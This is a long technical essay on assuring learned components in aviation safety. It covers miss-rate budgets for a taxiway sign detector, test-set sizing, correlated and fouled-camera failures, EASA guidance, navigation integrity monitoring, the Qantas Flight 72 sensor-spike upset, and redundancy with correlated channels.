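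Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues against borrowing hardware methods in this way. Fault trees and similar techniques assume that parts fail randomly at measured rates, whereas software failures come from the design, as when two parts of a program access the same variable in the wrong order. Khlaaf considers it infeasible to measure software safety through random failures, and adds that trying to do so does not help find design faults. The size and complexity of learned models add to the problem. Khlaaf recommends methods that start from the hazards of the whole system, such as the US military standard MIL-STD-882E.

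Delseny and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They think software standards that deal only with systematic errors do not fit learned models, which are also subject to random error because they depend on a sample of data. They argue that if the standards recognised random error, a model's specification should include an acceptable error rate, as a hardware component's does.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. Khlaaf was writing about general-purpose models such as GPT-3. Nobody can list all the possible uses of such a model, let alone predict how often each input will occur. The sign detector has one task and a bounded operational design domain, and its responses are clearly right or wrong. Khlaaf does not reject all probabilities, either, since one of the paper's examples gives a language-model hazard a likelihood between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹.

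Still, replacing a broken relay restores its function, whereas a fresh copy of a network makes the same mistakes. Multiplying the miss rates of two copies would wrongly treat their failures as independent, so a network's failure probability is safe to use only where probabilities are added, as in Pai's tree. Khlaaf is also right that the number does not reveal causes. A miss rate of 8 per cent at airport A does not show that every miss happens in low sun or heavy rain, which the developers would need to know to fix the network.

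Engineers can estimate a probability of 10⁻⁴ by counting failures, but not a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Delseny and colleagues point out that such small rates partly express an analyst's degree of belief, based on measured component failure rates and assumptions about how failures spread. They want every assessment to state which kind of probability it uses.

### From a safety objective to a miss rate

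An earlier safety assessment set the allowable probability of missing a sign at 4 in 10,000 per flight, as part of the braking alert's overall objective of 10⁻³ per flight hour. An aircraft meets two No Entry signs on an average flight, so Pai halves the missed-sign figure to 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation and then treats each taxi operation as a single encounter with a sign. The system has one camera and one network, so no second channel can catch an error.

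Since the detector needs 6 detections in 12 images, it fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If p is the probability of a miss in one image and the misses are independent, the binomial formula gives

probability of failure = sum from i = 7 to 12 of C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images are misses. For 7 misses there are 792 ways. With p = 0.1, each has a probability of 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, so exactly 7 misses occur with probability 0.000047. Adding the terms for 8 to 12 misses brings the total to 0.00005, a quarter of the permitted 0.0002. The objective would still be met at a miss rate of up to 0.124.

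Networks can readily achieve a miss rate of one sign in ten per image. The method is attractive because voting over 12 images reduces that to a very low error rate.

The required number of detections is a compromise. For each of three settings, the table gives the highest miss rate that meets the objective. The last column assumes, for illustration, that the network detects a non-existent sign in 10 per cent of images, again independently from image to image.

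| Detections needed out of 12 | Highest tolerable miss rate per image | Chance of a false confirmation in 12 images |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.0043 |
| 6 | 0.124 | 0.00054 |
| 7 | 0.083 | 0.00005 |

Requiring fewer detections makes the detector more tolerant of misses but increases false detections. Pai's calculation covers only misses and assumes that nothing else in view could be mistaken for a No Entry sign. Pai concedes that the requirements are too optimistic until they also cover false detections.

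### How many test images are enough

Developers cannot measure the true miss rate, only the rate on a set of test images. Pai therefore requires that the network miss at most 10 per cent of signs in the test and that its true miss rate not exceed 12.4 per cent. The test must be large enough that a network is very unlikely to meet the first limit while exceeding the second.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives a sufficient number. Let ε be the largest acceptable difference between the measured and the true rate, and δ the acceptable probability of a larger difference. The number of independent test images, n, must then be at least

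n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Pai sets δ to 0.001. The gap between the limits is 0.024, and a safety margin of one half reduces ε to 0.012. The developers therefore need ln(2,000) / (2 × 0.012²) images, which is 26,393 when rounded up. If the network misses exactly 10 per cent of them, its true miss rate is almost certainly below 0.112. At that rate, the binomial formula gives a failure probability of about 0.0001, half the objective.

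The inequality holds for any distribution of inputs, but it requires a large sample. Halving ε quadruples the number of images needed. Pai mentions that the normal approximation to the binomial distribution would need fewer images. With the same ε and δ, it gives about 6,800.

Both numbers are counts of independent images, but frames from the same video are not independent. If the developers filmed 2,200 approaches to a sign and kept 12 frames from each, they would have 26,400 images. If the frames within each approach were nearly identical, the test would contain little more information than 2,200 separate images. With n = 2,200, ε grows to 0.042, which is larger than the gap between the two limits.

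The developers must also keep the test images out of training. Hoeffding's inequality in this form applies to a function fixed before anyone looks at the data, whereas training selects a function because it fits the data. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes training data, used to build the model, from validation data, used to tune it, and test data, used to evaluate the finished model.

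A guarantee based on training images has to allow for every function that training could have selected. Delseny and colleagues use a classic bound that depends on the model's VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns it can fit. Leaving aside constants, the gap between training error and true error is at most about √(VC/N), where N is the number of training examples. For a deep network with a VC dimension of 100,000 and a gap of 10⁻⁵, N is about 10¹⁵. Even with the sign detector's figure of 0.012 as the gap, the same formula gives about 700 million images. Delseny and colleagues call the approach theoretically correct but intractable in practice, although researchers have looked for tighter bounds since the 1970s and proved some for particular cases. Pai suggests that the 26,393 calculation could also determine the size of the training set, but its formula has no term for the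 variety of functions that training chooses from, so it cannot support that use on its own.

Testing whole approaches would avoid some of these problems, because the developers would not have to assume anything about how the 12 images in an approach relate to one another. If the detector confirmed the sign in about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure, they could be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than 2 of every 10,000 approaches. This would require far more data, about 180,000 images, and one failure would mean extending the test.

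How much evidence is enough remains an open question. In their recommendations for the FAA and industry, Agogino and colleagues list the kinds of evidence developers should collect but deliberately do not specify how much is needed at each level of criticality.

### Twelve images of the same scene

Going from 0.1 to 0.00005 assumes that the misses are independent, and Pai says they are not. The images are consecutive views of one sign from one moving aircraft. At 30 knots, a pilot who takes 3 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 66 metres to stop. This leaves 19 metres of the 85-metre detection distance, or 1.2 seconds, for detecting the sign. Low sun or a dirty lens hardly changes in that time, so it could cause several misses in a row.

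In the extreme case, the network either detects the sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12. If it misses 10 per cent of signs in this way, the miss rate per image is still 0.1, but the detector fails in 10 per cent of taxi operations, which is 500 times the objective. Real images lie somewhere between this case and full independence, and the per-image miss rate does not show where.

Pai defends the assumption on two grounds. One is that the performance requirements follow mathematically from the safety objective, so they meet it by construction. The other is that the binomial model is used only to specify the requirements. To verify them, developers must use realistic, correlated image sequences and check the component against every requirement, including the original limit of 0.0002 per taxi operation and the limit of 0.1 per image.

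The second ground is sound if the test includes the conditions that cause correlated misses. A developer who tests complete sequences under those conditions will find out whether the misses break the limit of 0.0002. But the first ground holds only within the binomial model. In the extreme case above, the network satisfies the per-image requirement, but the component fails its objective by a factor of 500. The miss rate of 0.1 is therefore a useful design target, but meeting it is not evidence that the detector is reliable enough.

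Pai also considers whether the miss rate stays constant. If the mix of inputs drifts over the years, the rate drifts too, so the figure applies only while the distribution remains stable.

### A camera that is dirty for one flight

The assumption of independence depends on the assumption of a working camera. A camera fault affects all 12 images at once rather than causing occasional isolated misses, and it probably affects every sign until someone cleans or repairs the camera.

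Pai does not calculate such a case, so the following numbers are an invented illustration. Suppose that in one taxi operation in 1,000 the lens is fouled and the network's miss rate is 0.6 throughout. Within that operation, the misses are otherwise independent. The binomial formula with p = 0.6 gives a failure probability of 0.665. Over all operations,

probability of failure = 0.999 × 0.00005 + 0.001 × 0.665 ≈ 0.0007.

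This is more than three times the objective, yet the average miss rate per image has risen only from 0.1 to 0.999 × 0.1 + 0.001 × 0.6 = 0.1005. Putting 0.1005 into the binomial formula would still give a failure probability of about 0.00005. The test with 26,393 images would not reveal the problem, even if it included fouled images in the right proportion, because its tolerance of 0.012 is 24 times the increase in the average miss rate.

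| Undetected fouling | Average miss rate per image | Probability of failure per taxi operation |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.1000 | 0.00005 |
| Once in 10,000 operations | 0.1001 | 0.00012 |
| Once in 4,400 operations | 0.1001 | 0.0002 |
| Once in 1,000 operations | 0.1005 | 0.0007 |
| Once in 100 operations | 0.1050 | 0.0067 |

The detector meets its objective only if undetected fouling is rarer than about once in 4,400 taxi operations. Improving the network on clean images would not help much, because even if it never missed a sign through a clean lens, fouling once in 1,000 operations would still cause failures at a rate of 0.000665. The developers would have to improve the network's reading of fouled images, keep the lens clean, or warn the crew in at least 78 per cent of the affected operations.

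Corrupted data can be worse. If the link keeps repeating a frame of an empty taxiway, the network correctly reports no sign 12 times and the detector is certain to fail. By the same arithmetic, an undetected freeze must occur no more than about once in 6,700 operations.

Pai's fault tree has a separate event for random hardware failures, and a broken camera or link could go there with its own budget. Dirt on the camera is harder to classify, because no part has failed and the network responds to the image it receives. Neither budget includes errors caused by dirt if the hardware team counts only broken parts and the machine-learning team tests only clean images.

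Pai regards fragility to abnormal inputs as a sign that the developers defined the operational design domain too narrowly, and proposes to include such inputs in it. Developers would then divide the permitted miss rate of 0.124 between ordinary errors and errors caused by abnormal inputs. This would at least make someone responsible for the fouled lens. But the limit would still apply per image, which is the wrong unit for a fault that lasts a whole taxi operation. If ordinary misses take up 0.1, the remaining 0.024 would permit fouling in 4.8 per cent of operations, because fouling adds 0.5 to the miss rate in each operation it affects. The detector would then fail in about 3.2 per cent of all operations, 160 times the objective.

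### EASA's link between test results and safety assessment

EASA's concept paper sets out a general method for this kind of calculation. The method, MOC-SA-01-7, is one of the agency's anticipated means of compliance (MOC), which are suggested ways to meet its objectives. For a quantitative safety assessment, the performance metrics should give a conservative estimate of how often each failure mode of the learned component will occur. Overall accuracy would not be a suitable metric for the sign detector because it combines two failure modes, misses and false alarms.

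MOC-SA-01-8 covers the difference between performance in development and in service. The applicant estimates the error on new data by adding the generalisation gap to the error on known data, and adds margins to the performance requirements to allow for it. If the network misses 10 per cent of signs in development and the bound on the gap is 1.2 percentage points, the safety assessment should assume that it misses 11.2 per cent. If the bound is too loose for a practical margin, EASA suggests constraining the learning process further or changing the system's design.

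In the paper's worked example, applicants first describe the component's inputs, outputs and processing steps, list its failure modes and choose metrics for them. They then convert the metrics, with margins, into probabilities and calculate how post-processing changes them. Finally, they study the inputs with unusually high error rates, look for mitigations and derive the safety requirements.

EASA expects post-processing usually to improve performance, and the vote over 12 images does so when the miss rate is 0.1. When the fouled lens raises the miss rate to 0.6, however, the vote makes performance worse, giving a failure probability of 0.665. EASA also cautions applicants to take into account that the estimated errors are averages. In the fouled-camera example, the average barely changes while the failure probability rises fourteenfold, so studying high-error regions matters more than the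 average. Studying those regions would reveal the problem immediately if the data included images labelled as fouled. EASA acknowledges in a footnote to the concept paper that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is difficult and needs more research.

These estimates apply only to inputs within the operational design domain. EASA therefore expects applicants to provide monitoring and some other way to keep the operation safe when inputs fall outside that domain, including inputs from failed sensors.

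Applicants also have to plan how to check the figures in service. They should decide which data to record, and set metrics, thresholds and evaluation periods that would show whether the design assumptions still hold. For the sign detector, an airline could compare the recorded detections with the known positions of signs at each airport. If misses were independent at a rate of 0.1, about 11 per cent of approaches would contain three or more misses, and one in 20,000 would contain seven or more. In 10,000 taxi operations, the fouled-camera example would produce about seven unconfirmed signs, compared with one in every 20,000 under the independent model.

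## Integrity: being right or giving warning

A miss rate measures how often the sign detector misses a sign, but not how often the crew knew then that the detector was not to be trusted. A missed sign does less harm if the pilots have already received a message that the detector is unavailable, because they know that a lack of detection doesn't mean there is no sign.

### Integrity, reliability, availability and accuracy

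Suppose two sign detectors each go through 1,000 taxi operations with one No Entry sign.

| Result | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms the sign | 800 | 990 |
| Warns in time that it is unavailable | 199 | 0 |
| Stays silent without a warning | 1 | 10 |

Detector A fails to do its job 20 times as often as B, so it is much less reliable. Its availability, the share of time the crew can use it, is only about 80 per cent. But A misleads the crew once, compared with ten times for B, so A has higher integrity. For an alert that backs up two pilots, A may be the better design, as long as the pilots do not lose patience with a system that is off a fifth of the time. An aircraft that depended on the function would need both high integrity and high availability.

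Accuracy describes the usual size of errors. *Integrity* (2011), an article in Navipedia, the European Space Agency's encyclopedia of satellite navigation, explains that accuracy requirements in civil aviation tend to cover 95 per cent of errors. Integrity requirements cover between 99.999 and 99.9999999 per cent, and also include an alarm when performance becomes bad enough to be risky.

### The exact form in satellite navigation

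Engineers specify the integrity of a navigation system with three numbers. The *alert limit* is the largest error the system may have without issuing an alert. The *time to alert* is the longest permitted delay between the error exceeding that limit and the alert. The *integrity risk* is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit and no alert comes in time.

*Advanced RAIM*, a textbook chapter from Stanford University, gives the values for LPV-200, a type of approach in which satellite navigation guides the aircraft down to about 200 feet above the runway:

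P(vertical error > 35 m or horizontal error > 40 m, with no alert within 6 seconds) ≤ 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach

That is one approach in five million. The accuracy requirement for the same approach is that 95 per cent of vertical errors stay below 4 metres. If the errors followed a normal distribution that just met this requirement, their standard deviation would be about 2 metres, and an error of 35 metres, or 17 standard deviations, would practically never occur. When such an error does occur, the cause is a fault that the accuracy figure does not describe. A classifier's error rate on clean test images has the same limitation.

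A designer could meet almost any integrity target by switching the system off at the slightest doubt, so a continuity requirement limits interruptions. Once an LPV-200 approach has begun, the probability of losing the service must be no more than 8 × 10⁻⁶ in any 15 seconds, or about one interruption in 520 hours of use.

The receiver cannot measure its own error, because it would need to know its true position. It therefore calculates a *protection level*, a distance that the error exceeds with a probability no greater than the permitted integrity risk. The system is unavailable when the protection level is above the alert limit, whatever the actual error. With a vertical alert limit of 35 metres, four situations are possible.

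| Actual error | Protection level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 20 m | Normal use |
| 3 m | 38 m | Unavailable, although the position is good |
| 25 m | 20 m | Misleading information |
| 50 m | 20 m | Hazardously misleading information |

Most of this carries over to the sign detector. The error that matters is an unconfirmed sign, the time to alert has to leave the pilots room to brake, and the integrity risk could be a probability per taxi operation. But a classifier has no equivalent of the protection level. A self-monitoring receiver calculates the protection level from the satellites' positions and the errors it expects, and according to Navipedia the actual measurements do not affect the result. A classifier's score is calculated from the input that may be wrong, so it is not the same kind of measure of trust.

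### How a receiver checks satellites against one another

Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) uses spare satellites to detect faults. A receiver measures its distance to each satellite and solves for four unknowns (its three coordinates and its clock error). Four satellites are enough to calculate a position, but checking it requires more. With a fifth, the receiver can detect that one satellite is faulty, and with a sixth it can also exclude that satellite, as *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi Squared RAIM* explains.

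*Advanced RAIM* illustrates the principle with one coordinate and two measurements, each equal to the true position plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the readings are 0 and 10. The best estimate of the position is their average, 5. The receiver then computes

t = (second reading − first reading) / √2 = 10/1.41 ≈ 7.

The true position cancels out of the difference, so the receiver does not need to know it. Without a fault, t has a standard deviation of 1, so a value of 7 is almost impossible. At least one reading must be wrong, so the receiver raises an alarm.

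A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but lets larger faults go undetected. If the alarm is raised whenever t is beyond 3 in either direction, there is one false alarm in about 370 checks, and a fault has to shift the estimated position by about 2.1 to bring t to the threshold. Raising the threshold to 5 reduces false alarms to one in 1.7 million checks, but the shift then has to reach about 3.5.

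If only two readings are available and they disagree, there is no way to tell from them which is wrong. Suppose instead that there are three readings of 0, 0.4 and 10. The estimate from all three is 3.5. Leaving out the 10 lowers it to 0.2, and the two remaining readings agree. Leaving out either of the others gives an estimate of about 5 from two readings that still disagree. Many receivers could use the same method, which engineers call solution separation, in three dimensions. The receiver calculates its position with all satellites and again without each suspect satellite, and raises an alarm if any two of these results are too far apart.

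If both readings in the simpler example are too high by 10, the difference between them does not change, so t looks normal even though the estimate is wrong by 10. The RAIM algorithms in airliners today protect against only one fault at a time. Faults that affect several satellites at once are rare, though GLONASS, the Russian system, has had two.

A spoofer can deliberately produce consistent errors. *GNSS Spoofing Detection*, a paper from the University of Texas, describes an attack that shifts each measured distance so that they all fit one false position, which simple RAIM does not detect. The Federal Aviation Administration (2016) expected jamming to interrupt the service of certified receivers without harming their integrity, but warned that spoofing could put a wrong position on the pilots' displays with no flag, and called RAIM only partially effective. Aircraft systems also compare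 satellite positions with data from other sensors. Murphy (2026), in *GNSS RFI*, a Boeing presentation on interference, points out that engineers designed these comparisons for signal failures and that their effectiveness against spoofing has not been quantified. Many aircraft functions use the satellite date and time without a cross-check.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet suddenly pitched nose-down. The movement threw almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling and injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the accident to wrong sensor values that passed through the filter in the flight-control software. The software was conventional and behaved as its designers had specified.

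The values were for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls. The A330 has three units that each supply a value, and one of them had begun to send brief false values, or spikes, two minutes earlier. In many cases the unit's processor had attached the label of one measurement to the value of another. For example, the bits for an altitude of 37,012 feet gave 50.6 degrees when the computers read them as an angle of attack. The unit flagged its inertial data as invalid but sent the false angles as valid, and none of its built-in tests checked for this kind of error.

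The flight-control computers compared the three angles 25 times a second. If one differed too much from the median for more than a second, they ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. They normally calculated with the average of the angles from units 1 and 2, and limited how fast that average could change. If either of these two angles strayed from the median, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. They then took one new sample of the average without applying the rate limit or comparing the sample with the median.

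Airbus reproduced the recorded elevator movements with two spikes from unit 1 that began about 1.2 seconds apart.

| Time | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Value used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| During the next 1.2 seconds | A spike, then normal values | 2.3° | 2.3°, held in memory |
| At the end of the 1.2 seconds | 50.6°, a second spike | 2.3° | 26° |
| After the second spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | Falls gradually from 26° |

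Each spike lasted less than a second, so the computers never rejected the unit. They reacted to the 26 degrees as if the aircraft were about to stall and moved the elevators by 10 degrees to push the nose down. For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's control inputs had no effect. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later.

Averaging made the false value smaller but also harder to recognise. The computers switch off the stall protection if the angle they are using lies outside the range from −10 to 30 degrees. The raw value of 50.6 degrees was far outside that range, but the average of 26 was within it. The median of the three units would have stayed near 2.3 degrees, but Airbus did not use it because sensors 2 and 3 sit close together on the right side of the fuselage. When the aircraft slips sideways, both may be wrong in the same way and outvote sensor 1. The designers had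 also considered two units failing together, but had not fully considered frequent spikes from a single unit.

The crew heard repeated stall and overspeed alarms, but most of the messages were spurious, and none of those before the first dive indicated a problem with the flight controls. The captain worked out that his own display was unreliable and flew with the standby instruments. A warning contributes to integrity only if it identifies which output the user should distrust, and frequent false warnings can hide an important one.

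This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours. That rate, about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, is within the acceptable limit for a hazardous failure condition, but Airbus redesigned the algorithm anyway.

### Checks in front of a learned component

A classifier that used the angle of attack as a feature would have received the same spikes, also flagged as valid. Developers can put several kinds of check between the sensor and the classifier, but each typically misses certain kinds of error.

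A validity flag shows only the faults that the sender has detected. A range limit of 30 degrees on each raw value would have stopped the spike of 50.6 degrees, but not the spikes of 16.9 degrees that the flight recorder logged later in the flight. A rate limit would have stopped both. A jump from 2.3 to 50.6 degrees between samples 0.04 seconds apart corresponds to about 1,200 degrees per second, far faster than an airliner can move. But a slow drift passes a rate limit, and also passes a range limit until it becomes large. The check also needs a rule for when to trust the sensor again, which is where the fault on Flight 72 got through.

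Comparing a sensor's readings with a physical model can catch some drifts. In steady flight with level wings, the angle of attack is roughly the pitch angle minus the angle of climb. If the nose points 2.3 degrees up and the aircraft is neither climbing nor descending, the angle of attack should be about 2.3 degrees, and a reading of 5.3 degrees is suspicious even though it is an ordinary value. Gusts and sensor noise determine how small a difference the monitor can act on. The pitch angle must also come from a reliable source, because a faulty unit can get that wrong too, as happened on Flight 72. Such models can also miss most faults, as the test on simulated jet engines showed.

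Some physical checks also work for cameras. Noise makes successive frames from a real camera differ slightly, so an exact repeat suggests that the data link has frozen. At 30 knots, the aircraft moves 18.5 metres in the 1.2 seconds the sign detector takes to collect its 12 images, so a sign that was 85 metres away at the start should look 28 per cent larger at the end. If it stays the same size while the wheels are turning, the images are probably stale. A black frame is ambiguous without separate information about how dark it is outside.

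### Inputs outside the design domain

Even a sound input may lie outside the conditions for which the developers built the classifier. In its concept paper, EASA distinguishes the operational design domain of the learned component from the operational domain of the whole system that contains it. A means of compliance with the number MOC-SA-01-3 lists three measures and expects applicants to need one or more of them:

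- monitoring that detects when an input is outside the component's design domain or the system's operational domain
- functions that let the component continue to deliver the intended behaviour when an input is outside its design domain
- functions that let the system ensure safe operation when an input is outside the system's operational domain

Suppose snow is outside the domain of the sign network but within that of the braking alert. A monitor could recognise the snow, and the component could then use a stored map of sign positions or a second network trained on snowy images. If the airport is outside the domain of the whole system, for example because its signs have an unfamiliar design, the braking alert cannot work. For such cases, EASA expects alerts and procedures, so the pilots would get a message and continue without the system.

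EASA considers it relatively simple to monitor the boundaries when the input has few dimensions, as in a table of sensor readings, and much more complicated for images, video or language. Even with only two readings, checking each against its own range may not be enough. For example, suppose the standardised readings of two airspeed probes have a correlation of 0.99. Readings of 2 and 2 are plausible. Readings of 2 and −2 are each plausible alone, but probes that normally agree should never produce them together. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input is from the average in units of the usual variation in that direction, is 2 for the first pair and 28 for the second.

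No single pixel value indicates snow in an image. EASA suggests an out-of-distribution detector, which estimates whether an input resembles the training data. Rejecting inputs with low scores is not enough, because strange inputs can still get high scores. Some detectors instead measure how far the network's internal values for a new image are from those for the training images. Developers can also train a separate model to tell ordinary images from strange ones, though it may not recognise kinds of strange images that were missing from its examples.

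A monitor that flags only large distances from the average will miss a total loss of signal if the software fills each gap with the average value. The filled input has a distance of 0, so it scores as more normal than any real input. With 100 independent, standardised features, a typical input has a distance of about 10, because the squared deviations add up to about 100. The monitor also needs a lower limit on distance or a direct connection to the validity flags.

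A domain monitor also misses familiar inputs that lead to wrong answers, such as a frozen frame of a clear taxiway or a clean image that the network misclassifies. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on neural networks for collision avoidance, cites a systematic review that similarly concluded that monitoring during operation, formal proofs and restrictions on the system's architecture each meet only some certification objectives, and that none is sufficient at every level of criticality.

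### How much of the domain the data cover

Monitoring the boundary of the design domain is of little use if developers have left large parts of the domain untested, so EASA expects the test data to cover all of it. According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), this involves both completeness (the data span the combinations of conditions) and representativeness (the data follow the prescribed distribution). Most existing work deals only with completeness.

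*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure completeness. The method divides each variable into intervals, removes the combinations of intervals that do not matter for safety, and counts how many of the rest contain at least one tested case. The paper tries this on VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. Its five variables are the height difference between the two aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the time until they are closest, and the previous advice.

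| Stage | Combinations |
|---|---|
| All five variables | 55,296,000 |
| With one interval each for the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advice | 192,000 |
| Without combinations that the researchers judged unable to lead to a conflict | 76,416 |
| Covered by existing data | 2,001 |

The last reduction partly follows from simple physics. In these scenarios, the other aircraft flies level and the aircraft with the system can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or 53 feet per second. A conflict means a height difference of less than 100 feet. With τ seconds left, the aircraft can therefore only come into conflict if their height difference is at most

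100 + 53.3τ feet.

With 10 seconds left, the limit is 633 feet, so nobody has to test a difference of 1,000 feet at that point. Stefani and colleagues also exclude cases where the aircraft are moving apart vertically.

The existing data covered only 2.62 per cent of the remaining combinations. The file had 1.97 million rows, but they fell into just 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, an average of about 305 rows each. The data came from earlier simulations that were not designed for coverage. The method's main practical benefit is that it lists the missing combinations, which the developers can turn into new tests.

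The claim that the method keeps every safety-relevant combination needs some qualification. Limiting the height difference is conservative, but excluding aircraft that are moving away is less secure, because they can reverse their vertical motion before the closest approach. The largest reduction, from 55 million to 192,000, came from studying only the geometry of encounters with an aircraft in level flight. If the system makes errors only after particular earlier advice, or only when the other aircraft is climbing, covering all 76,416 combinations could still miss them.

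Stefani and colleagues describe coverage as necessary but not sufficient. A single test of a combination does not show that the system behaves correctly throughout it. They present the study as a proof of concept for a small number of variables. For a camera, ten conditions such as light, rain and dirt, each with five levels, make 9.8 million combinations. The method does not yet handle categories that have no natural order.

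### Declining to answer

When a monitor finds a problem, or the classifier itself is unsure, the component can abstain, which means that it gives no class and reports that it has none. If p is the probability that the top answer is right, answering has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of an error. Abstaining is therefore better when

p < 1 − (cost of abstaining / cost of an error).

If an error is 20 times as bad as abstaining, the component should answer only when p is at least 0.95. This rule works only if the classifier's score is close to the true probability. It would not have stopped the wrong answer in the earlier example of the lost airspeed signal, which had a score of 0.9999, so input checks have to come first.

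Suppose a network misclassifies 100 of 1,000 images, and a threshold then makes it abstain on 200, including 80 of the 100 it got wrong. It now makes 20 errors in 800 answers, so its error rate falls from 10 to 2.5 per cent. But it gives no answer for a fifth of the images, including 120 that it would have classified correctly.

The abstention also has to reach the crew. If the software that combines the 12 images counts an abstention as a non-detection, the crew can get an all-clear that the images don't support. The software needs a separate rule for abstentions, such as reporting the detector as unavailable if more than a few of the 12 images are unusable, and the crew has to get that message while the aircraft can still stop.

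### When most alarms are false

Suppose one input in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor detects 95 per cent of bad inputs but raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of good ones. Among ten million inputs, it correctly flags 950 of the 1,000 bad ones and wrongly flags 499,950 of the 9,999,000 good ones. Only 950 of its 500,900 alarms are correct, or about one in 527.

Detecting more of the bad inputs hardly changes this. Even if a monitor caught every bad input, only about one in 500 of its alarms would be correct. Lowering the false-alarm rate has a much larger effect.

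| False alarms on good inputs | Correct alarms, at 95 per cent detection |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 527 |
| 1% | 1 in 106 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | About 1 in 2 |

The monitor in the top row reduces the number of undetected bad inputs by a factor of 20. But the sign detector processes ten images per second, so a 5 per cent false-alarm rate means a false alarm every two seconds on average, and any crew would soon ignore the monitor.

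Developers can make the monitor wait for several alarms in a row. If the results for successive images are independent and a bad input lasts for at least three images, the monitor raises three consecutive alarms for 86 per cent of bad inputs but only 0.0125 per cent of good ones. About two in five of these triple alarms are correct. But the results may not be independent, because a patch of glare can cause a run of false alarms, just as low sun can cause a run of missed signs. Waiting also delays the response and misses short faults. The A330's computers waited one second before they rejected a unit, and the spikes on Flight 72 were shorter than that.

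The fouled lens shows the trade-off between integrity and availability. If the lens is fouled in one taxi operation in 1,000, a monitor that warned the crew in 95 per cent of those cases would reduce the probability of a failure without warning from 0.0007 to about 0.00008, well within the objective.

If the same monitor switched the alert off by mistake in 5 per cent of clean operations, however, the crew would lose it about 50 times for every fouled lens. Pai's assessment also limits loss of the alert to 10⁻³ per flight hour. Even a ten-hour flight with a single taxi operation would average 0.005 losses per flight hour, five times the limit. To meet the limit on a one-hour flight, the monitor would have to switch the alert off by mistake in fewer than one taxi operation in 1,000.

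## Independence: whether redundant channels fail together

A second sign detector could take over when a monitor switches off the first, or report a sign that the first misses. Aircraft designers duplicate most critical functions for these reasons. The benefit depends on how often both channels fail together, and channels that look separate on a wiring diagram may fail together surprisingly often.

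### Failures, development and inputs

Engineers use "independent" in three senses. Two channels have *independent failures* if knowing that one has failed does not change the probability that the other has failed. They have *independent development* if different people built them, preferably with different tools, designs and data. They have *independent inputs* if their data come from different sensors along different paths.

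The earlier pair of sign detectors have independent inputs because they use separate cameras, but they run the same network, so their development is not independent. If two networks from rival companies use the same camera, a frozen frame causes both to fail even though they were developed independently. Multiplying the channels' failure probabilities in a fault tree is justified only if their failures are independent. Separate development and separate inputs bring the channels closer to independent failure, but neither guarantees it.

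### The cost of a small correlation

Let p be the probability that each channel fails, and let ρ be the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. Then

P(both fail) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

The table shows the result for p = 0.0001.

| Correlation | Probability that both fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00000001 | 1 |
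| 0.0001 | 0.00000002 | 2 times |
| 0.01 | 0.000001 | About 100 times |
| 0.1 | 0.00001 | About 1,000 times |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 10,000 times |

With a correlation of 0.1, which statisticians usually regard as weak, when one channel fails the other fails with it about 10 per cent of the time, instead of the 0.01 per cent expected if the channels were independent. The second term of the formula outweighs the first once ρ exceeds p, so the more reliable the channels are, the smaller their correlation must be to be negligible.

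Failures can be correlated even if neither channel affects the other, because some inputs are hard for both. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies Eckhardt and Lee's model of this effect to AI systems that write and check software. In this model, the probability that both systems fail is the product of their average failure rates plus a covariance, which is positive when the same inputs are difficult for both.

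Suppose two sign networks each miss 1 per cent of signs in ordinary light and 50 per cent in low sun, which occurs on 2 per cent of approaches. Their misses are independent within each lighting condition. Each network misses 1.98 per cent of signs overall, so if their misses were also independent overall, both would miss the same sign 0.04 per cent of the time. The true rate is 0.98 × 0.01² + 0.02 × 0.5², or 0.51 per cent, which is 13 times higher. The correlation between their misses is 0.24, entirely because low sun raises both miss rates at the same time.

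### Voting among three sensors

With three sensors, a computer can take the median reading, which is reasonable as long as at least two of the sensors are right. On Qantas Flight 72, the median would have stayed close to the true angle of attack.

Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, give the probability that two or more of three independent versions of a program fail together. The same formula holds for sensors:

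P(vote fails) = 3p² − 2p³

If each of three sensors fails independently with a probability of 0.0001 per use, the probability that at least two fail in the same use is about 0.00000003. This is three times the probability that both sensors in a pair fail, because three sensors form three pairs. However, the third sensor lets the system keep working after one failure. A pair that shuts down whenever its sensors disagree would lose the function about once in 5,000 uses.

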